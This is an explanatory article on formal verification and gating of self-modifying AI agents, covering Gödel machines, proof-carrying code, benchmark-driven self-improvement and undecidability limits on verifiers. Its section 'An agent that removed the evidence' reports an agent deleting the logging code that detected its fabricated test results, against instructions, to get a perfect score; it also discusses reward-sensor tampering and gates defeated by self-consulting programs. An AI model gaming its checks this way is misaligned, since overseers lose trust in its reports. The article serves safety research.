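# Formal verification of AI agents that reason about their own code

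## What does it mean for an agent to reason about its own code?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets an exact specification, usually with a second program to check the proof. Engineers have used it on compilers, chips and operating system kernels. An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. If it can act on its own source code, it may have to prove something about itself or about the program it will become.

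In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a theoretical machine that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Agents that improve their own programs now exist, but most do so without such proofs. In *SEVerA*, Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe systems in which a large language model writes an agent program, the program calls other models, and training then tunes those models to the task. They observe that existing frameworks of this kind give no formal guarantee of safety or correctness.

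### A small program and its proof

Suppose a heater takes its setting from this program:

```
cap(x):
    if x > 100: return 100
    else: return x
```

A *specification* is an exact statement of what a program must or must not do. A reasonable one here is that cap(x) ≤ 100 for every integer x. The proof is short:

1. Either x > 100 or x ≤ 100.
2. If x > 100, the first branch runs and cap(x) = 100, which is at most 100.
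3. If x ≤ 100, the second branch runs and cap(x) = x, which is at most 100.
4. So cap(x) ≤ 100 in either case.

These four lines cover infinitely many inputs. To make them fully rigorous, we write them in a *formal system*, a precise language with axioms and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. Here the axioms are facts about the order of the integers and about what "if" and "return" do. A proof is a list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule.

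Checking such a list takes no insight, so a machine can do it. A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a text only if it is a valid proof in a given formal system, and it can be very small. John Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, puts the logical core of the HOL Light prover at about 400 lines of code. Whatever finds the proofs can be arbitrarily large and unreliable, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

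The proof shows only that the program meets its specification, though, and the specification may omit something the user wants. A program that always returns 0 also satisfies "cap(x) ≤ 100", but it leaves the house cold. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) imagines a similar case, in which a proving tool delivers a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than its user intended. No checker can catch that error, because the proof itself is valid.

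The formal system can also be at fault. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. For example, a program that returns x + 1 might have the specification that its output exceeds its input. Axioms that treat machine integers as unbounded make this easy to prove and never lead to a contradiction. But on a real 64-bit processor the claim fails at the largest number, where the sum wraps around, so the axioms are consistent but unsound for that machine. In Schmidhuber's sample axiom for a 64-bit instruction pointer, the pointer goes up by one at each step provided it has not reached its maximum, which avoids this error.

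### Programs that contain their own source

It may seem that no program could hold a full copy of its own text. The copy would have to contain a copy, and so on without end. The way out is to store a template with a hole in it, and to fill the hole with the template. Two lines of Python do it:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a text in which %r marks the hole. The second line prints that text with the hole filled by a quoted copy of the text itself, so the output is exactly the two-line program. Programmers call a program that prints its own source a *quine*.

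Printing is only one use. The program could equally keep the finished text in a variable and count its letters, or search for proofs about it. Stephen Kleene had proved the general fact in 1938, before there were electronic computers to try it on. *Kleene's recursion theorem* holds that for any computable procedure Q that takes a program text and an input, there is a program p such that, for every input y,

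p(y) = Q(p, y).

On the left p is running, while on the right it is a piece of text that Q works on. (If one side never finishes, neither does the other.) A programmer may therefore write any program as though a variable called "my source code" were available from the start. On an ordinary computer the program could read its own file, but the theorem shows that it needs no file or outside help, and that this kind of self-knowledge involves no paradox. Schmidhuber relies on this when he includes a description of the machine's hardware and initial software in the initial software itself.

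Source text is fixed, but a running program changes some of its memory by reading it, which limits self-inspection. For example, the instruction pointer changes many times while a routine tries to copy it. Schmidhuber's machine first checks whether a section of memory would change while being read and, if so, does not turn it into a theorem.

### Proofs as numbers

An agent that reasons about its own proofs needs a language that can describe proofs. Kurt Gödel found in 1931 that ordinary arithmetic is such a language. Each symbol gets a code, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". The formula 0=0 then has the codes 1, 2, 1, which can be combined into a single number by using them as exponents of successive primes: 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factorising 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number in the same way.

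Checking a proof is mechanical, so "the number n codes a valid proof of the formula with number m" is a relation between numbers, like "n is divisible by m" but much longer to write out. The standard system for expressing such relations is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and induction. For any sentence φ, PA can express "some number codes a PA proof of φ". Logicians abbreviate that sentence as □φ and call the square the *provability box*.

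Two notations look alike here, and confusing them causes most of the trouble newcomers have with the subject. PA ⊢ φ is a remark that people make from outside, to the effect that a proof of φ in PA exists. □φ, as Levine stresses, is a sentence of arithmetic that PA itself can use as a line in a proof. Three *derivability conditions* connect the two. The logician Martin Löb formulated them as a simpler replacement for conditions that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had set down in 1939, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*:

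1. If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. Given an actual proof, PA can work through its number and confirm that it codes a proof.
2. PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ, one can join them and add a last line, ψ.
3. PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. PA can carry out the reasoning behind condition 1 for itself.

If PA ⊢ φ → ψ, then condition 1 gives PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ), and condition 2 then gives PA ⊢ □φ → □ψ. So whenever PA proves that one claim implies another, it also proves that if the first is provable, the second is too.

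The list does not include a fourth condition, □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ"). Every instance of this condition is true because PA is sound, but by Löb's theorem, PA proves an instance only when it also proves φ.

Quining works for sentences too. For any property that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "my own number has this property". Gödel's "I am not provable" is the best-known example. Arithmetic can also describe programs, because the step-by-step record of a run is a string of symbols and can be given a number. PA can therefore prove facts about a program that searches for PA proofs, such as "if φ has a proof, this program will find it and switch on the light". An agent that runs such a program can find proofs about itself.

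### Predicting, proving and approving

An agent that has its own source code might try to predict its output by running a complete copy of itself. If that is its first step, it never reaches the second, because each copy starts by running another. Kleene's theorem also limits less direct methods. Suppose P is a computable predictor that always halts and gives 0 or 1 as its forecast of what program p will return on input y. Let Q(p, y) = 1 − P(p, y). The theorem then supplies a program d with d(y) = 1 − P(d, y). This program computes the forecast about itself and returns the opposite, so P is wrong about d on every input. The slides *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) use the same argument against Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that forecasts a string of bits by considering all the programs that could have produced it and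 giving shorter ones more weight. Even with a special oracle to deal with programs that never halt, the method cannot safely include programs that consult the oracle about themselves.

Particular programs can still work out what they will do, but this can cause problems. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that must choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. Its program looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose it found a proof of "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". It would take the five, which would make the first half of the sentence true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false first part counts as true. So the sentence is true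 if it is provable. The agent's formal system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the sentence itself. Given enough time to search, the agent takes the five.

Proving a property of oneself asks for less than prediction. Put a planning routine of any size in front of the heater's cap:

```
agent(x):
    a = plan(x)
    if a > 100: return 100
    else: return a
```

Even if nobody can predict what plan(x) will produce, the four-line proof, with a in place of x, still shows that anything this agent returns is at most 100. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for settling such questions for all programs, but a proof about this one is still possible. The proof assumes that the planner can only return a number. If the planner can also edit the two lines below it, the proof may no longer apply to the program that is running.

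The hardest task is approving a rewritten version. Suppose agent A is considering a successor, B. If B can never change its own code, this is ordinary verification, in which A looks for a proof that B's program meets a specification. But if B can rewrite itself, its later behavior depends on which program C it approves, and C may in turn approve D. A cannot check these decisions one by one because they depend on observations that nobody has made yet and proposals that nobody has written, and B may settle them with proofs that A has never found.

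Giving A more computing power would not remove the difficulty. If A could work out in detail everything B would do, A would already be as capable as B, and there would be little reason to build B. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit behind much of this literature, calls this the Vingean principle in its *New report* (2015), after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which justified their belief that its moves would aim at a win. A must judge B in the same abstract way, by proving something about how B decides that covers every decision B might reach. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) describe the engineering version of this problem as building a system that can replace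 itself, including its replacement mechanism, while always satisfying some safety property.

Schmidhuber's design accounts for later rewrites in the theorem it requires the machine to prove. Before switching to new code, the machine must prove that switching now yields higher expected utility than continuing with the old code, where utility is total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The old code would have kept searching for other rewrites, so the comparison already includes every alternative it might have found later. The new code's future includes any rewrites it will make, so the same proof covers those too. This is an elegant statement of what must be proved, but it gives little help in proving it when the new code will itself act on proofs. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem also assumes only that the axioms are consistent. Strictly, they need to be sound, since a consistent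 system can prove a false comparison.

### An agent that acts only on proof

The simplest agent that puts these pieces together is a *proof-gated agent*. It has a specification S, a formal system T, a checker for T, and a limit L on the length of proofs:

```
for each candidate action a:
    for each text t of at most L characters:
        if the checker accepts t as a proof in T
           that a meets S:
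            do a, and stop
do nothing
```

A practical version would use a language model or some other search method to suggest actions and proofs, rather than trying every text in turn. This would not weaken the guarantee, which depends only on the gate. The guarantee holds because the agent performs an action only if the checker has accepted a proof that the action meets S, the checker accepts only genuine proofs in T, and T is sound, so what it proves is true. Doing nothing needs a separate argument because it is not always safe, as when a self-driving car on a motorway stops making decisions.

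The drawback is that the agent passes over every good action that has no proof or whose shortest proof is longer than L. Schmidhuber accepts the same limitation in his machine, which has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove to be one.

Amin (2026) classifies gates, the mechanisms that admit or reject changes to a running system, partly by the evidence they examine. This may be a record of a sandboxed trial run, a type derivation, or a proof that a small kernel has checked. The proof-gated agent requires the strictest of these kinds of evidence. Amin also distinguishes gates that the system can modify from those it cannot. The proof-gated agent can modify its gate if "replace my code with Y" is among its candidate actions.

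Logical agents of this type were the usual test case in early work on whether an agent's properties persist through its successors, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, recount. James Payor works with a very small one in *working through a small tiling result* (2025). His bots answer two questions: whether they accept a piece of chocolate, and whether they accept a given bot Y as their successor. Accepting the chocolate stands for safe behaviour. Payor calls a bot X *good* if, in every finite chain of bots that starts with X and in which each accepts the next, all of them accept the chocolate. Talking about whole chains avoids a circular definition, in which a good bot would be one that accepts only good bots. His first bot takes the chocolate, and accepts Y exactly when it can prove that Y is good:

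accepts(Y) ↔ □good(Y).

Here the box stands for provability in T. We can argue from outside T that this bot is good. It takes the chocolate itself, and any successor it accepts is provably good, hence good if T is sound. If the bot is offered an exact copy of itself, it needs a proof in T that the copy is good before it can accept. The natural proof is the argument just given, but that argument relies on the step from □good(Y) to good(Y) for every Y the copy might accept, including bots that are not good. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T cannot prove that step for those bots.

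## Why might proof control a self-modifying AI better than testing?

An agent that acts only on proof misses good changes that have no short proof, and Payor's bot could not even accept a copy of itself. The obvious alternative is to run each new version on a set of test tasks and keep it if it does well. Engineers check most software this way, and most people who have built self-improving agents do the same. The case for proof depends on how well testing works over a long series of rewrites.

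### The argument from accumulating errors

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Testing examines a program on a sample of inputs.
2. A capable agent will meet situations unlike anything in the sample. Its own actions will bring some of them about, and opponents may search for others.
3. So a new version can pass its tests even though it has lost a safety property that the old version had.
4. An agent that keeps rewriting itself runs this risk at every rewrite, and a version that has lost the property can hand the defect on to its successors.
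5. So over enough rewrites the agent will probably lose the property, even if each round of testing is quite reliable.
6. A proof covers every input, so a chain of proved rewrites does not run that risk.

**Conclusion:** if a property has to survive a long chain of rewrites, we should ask for proof rather than test results.

Suppose a rewrite of cap in the heater program returns 500 when x is 73,412 and is correct otherwise. A thousand tests on random integers from the first million will miss the fault about 99.9% of the time. Anyone who tries to redo the four-line proof will find it at once, because the new branch returns a number above 100. In general, if a fault affects a fraction q of inputs, the probability that n random tests all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. If the fault affects one input in 10,000, a thousand tests miss it about 90% of the time.

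If each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of losing the property without anyone noticing, the chance that the property survives n rewrites is 0.999ⁿ. That is about 90% after 100 rewrites, 37% after 1,000, and less than 1% after 5,000. To have a 99% chance of keeping the property through 1,000 rewrites, we would need to reduce the risk per rewrite to about one in 100,000.

This calculation assumes that the risk is constant. The risk could fall along the chain if better agents are also better at checking their successors, or rise if later versions become harder to understand. If it starts at 0.1% and halves at each rewrite, the total never exceeds 0.2%, however long the chain. The calculation also assumes that the rewrites are independent. Suppose instead that half of all test suites have no relevant gap and the other half let through a 0.2% risk per rewrite. The average risk is still 0.1%, but the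 chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites rises to 57%. Finally, the calculation assumes that the loss is permanent, but developers who keep old versions can go back to one if somebody notices the fault.

Proof moves the risk from individual rewrites to the assumptions they share. Suppose every rewrite comes with a proof, from the same axioms, that it meets the same specification, and the same checker accepts each proof. If the axioms are true of the machine, the checker works and the specification expresses what we want, then the thousandth version is as safe as the first. If there is a 1% chance that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, the specified property has at least a 99% chance of holding throughout, however long the chain of rewrites. People can also focus on checking these few fixed assumptions instead of a thousand programs.

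But a mistake in the axioms or the specification affects every version at once. A longer chain of rewrites is then riskier, because each rewrite is another opportunity to exploit the mistake. Each rewrite also carries a small risk because computers occasionally malfunction. Schmidhuber accepts that theorems proved on real, error-prone hardware are true only with some probability.

Premise 6 therefore holds only relative to the axioms. Testing has an advantage here because it runs the real program on the real machine, including the parts that nobody thought to model. The program that returns x + 1 can be proved correct from the axioms for unbounded integers, but a single test at the largest 64-bit number would expose the error. So the argument favours keeping tests and adding proofs for properties that we can state exactly and that rare inputs could violate.

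### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) use this reasoning to propose a plan for controlling artificial general intelligence. They think that developers, like cryptographers, should design for an adversary more capable than themselves, and that fine-tuning a model towards human preferences is inadequate against one.

Tegmark and Omohundro's basic component is *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. A program comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. The receiving computer checks the proof before running the program, so the computer's owner does not have to trust whoever wrote the program or the proof. The method was originally applied to modest properties such as type safety, which stops a program from, for example, treating text as a memory address. Tegmark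 and Omohundro want to extend it to much richer specifications. They divide the work into discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code and generating the proof. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI. AI could do the rest, but it would not be allowed to write the proof checker.

This division of labour works because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, while the time to check one grows only in proportion to its length. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for the Metamath proof system. Even a hostile AI could therefore write the proof, because the checker would reject an invalid one.

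They also expected AI to make the search for proofs manageable, partly by breaking proofs into pieces. A blind search for a 40-bit proof has about a trillion candidates. If someone can guess a halfway point, the search splits into two 20-bit searches with about two million candidates in total. In 2023 they wrote that fully automatic code verification didn't exist yet but was likely to arrive soon. Automated provers have improved enormously since then, and automating the proofs now looks like the least doubtful part of the plan.

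The next component is *provably compliant hardware*, chips that run code only if it carries a proof that it meets the chip's specification. This matters for self-modification because the check happens outside the agent. Each rewritten version would need its own proof before the chip would run it. *Provable contracts* apply the same kind of check to physical devices such as drones and laboratory machines. *Meta-contracts* govern changes to the contracts, for example by setting a voting procedure.

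Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a terrorist group that wants to use AI to design and release a virus. The design software would not produce a design without a proof that it was safe for humans, the data centre would not run uncertified software, and the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require their own proof. The group would have to get past all of these checks. Each check would need a formal definition of what is dangerous, however, and nobody has one for a DNA sequence. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with properties that are easier to specify, such as "nobody can gain access to this computer without valid credentials".

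Their subtitle calls this the only path to controllable AGI. The argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorems. Under the completeness theorem, any statement that is true in all models of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. Even the largest computer has a finite number of states. So, they argue, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find it, and a malicious one would use it.

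This argument is roughly right for a single computer cut off from the world. In principle, one could check every state the computer can reach, so if the property holds, a proof exists, though it may be far too long to write down. The argument is weaker outside that setting. A claim with no proof is false in *some* model of the axioms, but that model need not be the actual world, because the axioms may leave out a fact that would settle the claim. A flaw can also exist without anyone ever finding it.

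The narrower claim that we have no guarantee without a proof still holds. Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one that people are extremely confident is safe, and they are arguing about the second. They apply the same distinction to evaluations, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient because tests can reveal problems but cannot establish that there are none. Read this way, the "only path" claim is hard to deny, but it is also close to a definition of "guarantee". The important question is how many of the things we care about can be guaranteed.

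Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that some components of the plan do not exist yet. Their list of open problems includes a formal framework for compliant hardware, sensors whose readings we can prove valid, and proofs that a device will detect every physically possible form of tampering. They also expect most of the proof-carrying programs not to be neural networks, so someone would first have to turn what networks have learned into ordinary code.

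### How a Gödel machine works

Unlike the agent in that plan, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite its gate, which is part of its own program. The machine works in five stages.

It starts with two programs that share the processor. One deals with the environment using any method the designer likes, even a quite bad one, and the other searches for proofs.

The designer supplies axioms that specify how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what the memory contained at the start (including both programs), what the designer knows about the environment, and which inputs count as reward. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, total reward goes up by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. Other axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the utility function u.

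**The searcher runs small programs that write proofs.** Schmidhuber calls them *proof techniques*. A technique can add a line to a proof only through instructions that insert an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record what some part of memory currently contains. Since no instruction can add an incorrect line, the machine needs no separate proof checker. The searcher gives each technique w a probability P(w), which is higher for shorter programs. In phase i, it runs every technique with P(w) of at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱP(w) steps. Shorter techniques therefore get more time, but every technique eventually runs.

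**A technique proposes a new program and tries to prove the target theorem.** Schmidhuber calls the proposed program *switchprog*. In slightly simplified notation, the theorem is

u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 0).

Setting the switchbit to 1 hands control to switchprog, while leaving it at 0 continues the current program, including its search for something better. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time, and the machine confirms that it can still meet the deadline.

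When the last line of a proof has the form of the target theorem, the machine sets the bit and runs switchprog, which can overwrite all the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem shows that any switch made this way is "globally optimal" if the axioms are sound. Here, that means only that switching now is better than waiting for whatever the existing searcher would have found later. The new program may not be the best possible, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a change to make.

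The design is attractive as a means of control because the machine can replace its utility function only if it proves that doing so is better according to the *old* one, so it cannot simply give itself an easier goal. The rest of the program has no such protection. Schmidhuber points out that the machine may delete its proof searcher in an environment where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever. A safety limit would persist only if the designer wrote it into the utility function or added it to the target theorem.

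The proofs also rely on the axioms' exact definition of reward. If the machine could prove that interfering with a sensor would make those two input bits read 11 more often, it would count the interference as an improvement, whatever the designer had intended the bits to mean. Proof would protect such a machine from mistakes in reasoning about its goal, but the goal itself could still be badly chosen.

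### Why nobody has built a useful one

Some target theorems are easy to prove. Schmidhuber mentions a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. Making the change takes almost no time compared with the machine's lifetime, so a short proof may show that it is worthwhile without calculating the utility of rewriting or of not rewriting.

Most changes people would want to make to a real agent are hard to prove beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider giving a coding agent more tools, such as a code search or a way to run tests. Whether a tool helps depends on the task and on how the underlying language model was trained, and a tool that works well in one setting may hinder the agent in another. Proving a benefit would require axioms that describe how the model responds, and nobody knows how to write them. Zhang and colleagues conclude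 that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions.

The search is also extremely slow in its original form. If some technique w would find the proof in f steps, Schmidhuber's searcher needs at most about f/P(w) steps. The factor 1/P(w) does not depend on how hard the problem is, so big-O notation leaves it out, but it still affects the actual running time. If w is 100 bits long, then P(w) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a proof that w would find in one second could take the searcher about 4 × 10²² years. The machine can replace its searcher with a faster one, but it has to use the slow searcher to find the proof that allows this. Schmidhuber ends by asking which useful theorems a builder should include at the start so that the machine does not have to derive them.

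The optimality theorem applies to any initial searcher, so a builder today could start with a modern AI prover. That would make the search much easier but do little about the missing axioms. There are also two theoretical obstacles. An agent has trouble proving that its own proofs are trustworthy, as Payor's bot did, and no general procedure can decide which changes are improvements. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove a version of the second result in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, and observe that the builders of practical systems have replaced proof with statistical approximation.

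### Replacing proof with benchmarks

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps Schmidhuber's idea of an agent that edits its own code and replaces the target theorem with a test score. It begins with one simple coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that have high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
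2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and then more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

Over 80 iterations the agents developed a more precise editing tool, learned to make several attempts at a task, and began using a second model to choose the best attempt. The gains carried over to a different model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model used in the search with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of tasks on the SWE-bench benchmark and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

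A proof requirement would have blocked the path that led to the best agent on SWE-bench. Two of that agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A Gödel machine would accept such a version only with a proof that it would lead to better results later, and nobody could have supplied one.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, look more closely at this pattern. (Schmidhuber is one of the authors.) They found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The measures that earlier systems used to choose parents had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with long-term improvement. Their system instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

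clade score = tasks passed by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade.

For example, suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tasks and its two children pass 20 of 60 each. Agent B passes 24 of 60, but its children pass 33 and 36. Although A's own score is higher (50% against 40%), B has the higher clade score (52% against 39%), so the Huxley machine is more likely to choose B as a parent. This estimate's correlation with long-term improvement was 0.63 on one benchmark and 0.78 on the other.

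Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the *true* long-term value of each clade could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. Their theorem assumes that only the final agent's score counts, that developers can repeat trials under the same conditions, and that finding proofs uses no resources. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine for a single life, in which searching for proofs takes time away from earning reward. The theorem therefore gives a reason to think that clade scores are a sensible guide for the search, but it does not extend any guarantee to the Huxley machine, which has only an estimate of the true value.

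Two successors appeared in 2026. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues) changes the evidence an agent sees before it edits itself. The agent may see its own attempts at two different tasks, or another lineage's attempt at the same task, instead of one failed attempt. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, because fixed benchmarks become too easy and agents may learn to exploit them. The table gives scores before and after the search.

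| System | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin | Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Huxley | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% |
| Mendel | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |
| Red Queen | DeepSWE | 68.8% | 82.1% |

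The Huxley and Mendel rows come from Liu and colleagues, who gave both systems the same starting agent, model and budget. The Darwin machine used older models, so its rows are not comparable with the Huxley and Mendel rows. The "before" figure for the Red Queen machine is for GPT-6 Astra in a standard setup. A Huxley-style search with a fixed evaluator reached 75.0% on the same tasks.

No proof-based system has come close to gains this large. But the scores measure coding ability, and none of these systems checks that a rewrite preserves a safety property. For safety, Zhang and colleagues relied on sandboxes, time limits, human monitoring and a record of every change. The agents also could not modify the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive. Liu and colleagues warn that a bad edit can persist in descendants, which is premise 4 of the argument for proof.

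Their results also illustrate premise 2 in a small way. An agent that the Huxley method had evolved on Polyglot scored slightly lower than its ancestor on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro (13.3% against 16.7%). The set of tasks was small, so the difference could be chance, and the Mendel agent improved to 26.7%. Still, the Huxley agent's 27-point improvement on Polyglot brought no visible benefit on SWE-bench Pro.

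The Red Queen machine is relevant to the argument about accumulating errors because its test keeps changing. The search runs in periods, and the evaluator stays fixed within each one. At the end of a period, a new evaluator can take over only if it does better than the current one on a fixed set of examples with known answers. Iacob and colleagues show that if every measured score is within η of the true score, the chosen evaluator is at most 2η worse than the best candidate. If the original evaluator remains among the candidates, the winner is never more than 2η worse than the original, even after a thousand replacements.

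Errors need not accumulate if every version is held to the same fixed standard. This counts against premise 5, but only for qualities that noticeably affect an average score. The heater's fault at 73,412 lowers the average by one part in a million, so a limit of 2η would not exclude it. The case for proof is therefore strongest for rare failures with serious consequences.

### An agent that removed the evidence

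Zhang and colleagues also report a case in which an agent gamed its evaluation. The language model behind their agents sometimes made up test results without running anything, and they used the Darwin machine to work on this problem. Whenever an agent used a tool, its code recorded special markers in the log. Agents were scored out of 2 and lost points if those markers appeared in the model's own text, which meant the model was imitating a tool instead of using it.

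One lineage improved the logging and filtered out the imitations, and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer catch them. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection code from the agents, and they found this kind of gaming more common when they left it visible.

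A proof of the same criterion would have failed in the same way, so this case does not clearly favor proof over testing. "No markers appear in the model's text" was true of the agent that cheated, and a checker would have accepted a proof of it. A second requirement, that every real use of a tool must record a marker, would have ruled out this cheat. This is a simple property of the code, so a verifier could have enforced it at every rewrite. An ordinary test could also have caught this deletion, but not every later edit that made the logging fail only in unusual cases.

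At present the chains of rewrites are short. The Darwin machine's main runs produced 80 new agents each, so no line of descent could contain more than 80 rewrites. If each rewrite had a 0.1% chance of breaking a safety property, the property would survive 80 rewrites about 92% of the time. AI systems are also uneven at building other agents. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), where AI systems had to develop agents on their own, only 5 of 39 configurations beat the average of the human-built baseline, and 4 of those 5 used proprietary frontier models.

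All the Gödel-machine successors described here rewrite only the code around the language model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training script and so produce a new model. Changing a few lines of that script could then alter the new model's behaviour everywhere, and a proof about those lines would not be enough to show that a safety property still held.

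## Which programs can no verifier judge correctly?

A gate, whether it relies on tests or proofs, is a program that reads another program and returns yes or no. Computability theory limits how often such a program can be right. The basic limit is the *halting problem*. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program M and input w, whether M eventually stops on w. Any such predictor fails on a program built to do the opposite of what the predictor forecasts.

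### Rice's theorem

Suppose someone offers a verifier that reads any heater program, always finishes, and correctly answers whether the heater ever returns a number above 100. For any M and w, we could give it this program:

```
heater(x):
    run M on w
    return 500
```

If M stops on w, the heater returns 500. If M runs forever, the heater never returns anything, so it never returns a number above 100. We could therefore use the verifier's answer to determine whether M stops on w, so no such verifier can exist.

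Henry Gordon Rice published the general result in 1953. A property of programs is *behavioural* if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, including whether it outputs anything. It is *nontrivial* if some programs have it and others do not. By *Rice's theorem*, if a property is both behavioural and nontrivial, no program that always finishes can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

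Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text or running time. We can count a program's lines, and we can check whether it stops within a million steps on input 0 by running it for that long. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that traits such as being contained or moral do not automatically fall under the theorem either, so it may be possible to decide them for arbitrary machines.

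The theorem also allows a verifier that sometimes answers "unknown", or one that rejects every program it cannot prove safe. It does not apply to any single program, because either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is a correct procedure for that program, although we may not know which.

### A rewrite that is good only if the gate rejects it

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to agents that propose changes to themselves. A gate V takes the current program p and a candidate q, always finishes, and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. It could be a test suite, a reward model or an automated reviewer. The gate is *sound* if it accepts only real improvements and *complete* if it accepts all of them.

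To keep the argument simple, they give a program a score J of 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and a score of 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. The candidate is

```
q(0):
    if V(p, q) = 1: return 0
    else: return 1
```

By Kleene's recursion theorem, q can have its own text available to pass to V. There are two cases:

1. If V accepts q, then q returns 0 and J(q) = 0. V has accepted a program that is no better than p, so V is not sound.
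2. If V rejects q, then q returns 1 and J(q) = 1. V has rejected an improvement, so V is not complete.

So no gate that always finishes is both sound and complete. The argument works for any score that depends only on behaviour, as long as one program can score higher than another. To show this, we replace "return 0" with a low-scoring program and "return 1" with a high-scoring one.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, once p is fixed, this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof also constructs a program that defeats the gate by consulting it. They see this as a formal counterpart of an agent gaming its evaluator.

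A sound gate makes the less harmful of the two errors. It rejects q, so the agent misses one improvement but accepts nothing unsafe. The proof-gated agent behaves this way if its formal system is sound. It finds no proof of at most L characters that q is an improvement, so it rejects q, and q then does return 1. A proof that q returns 1 exists, because we can write out the gate's run step by step. But that proof must be longer than L characters, or the gate would have found it. A gate with a larger limit could accept this q, but it would misjudge a different candidate.

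Even with no limit on proof length, infinitely many true improvements cannot be proved in a fixed sound system. A proof that q improves on p must show that J(p) = 0, and p may score 0 because it runs forever. Suppose every true improvement had a proof. We could then fix a q with J(q) = 1 and search through all proofs, which would eventually list every p that scores 0. Running all programs side by side would eventually list every p that scores 1. Every program would appear on one of the two lists, so we could compute J for every program, which Rice's theorem rules out. If only finitely many improvements had no proof, we could add those to the list by hand and reach the same contradiction.

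### Searching, flipping coins and hiding the gate

A developer might only need to find one improvement whenever the proposals contain one, rather than get a verdict on every candidate. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a searcher S, which reads p and the code of the program that generates proposals, and returns one of the proposals or "none".

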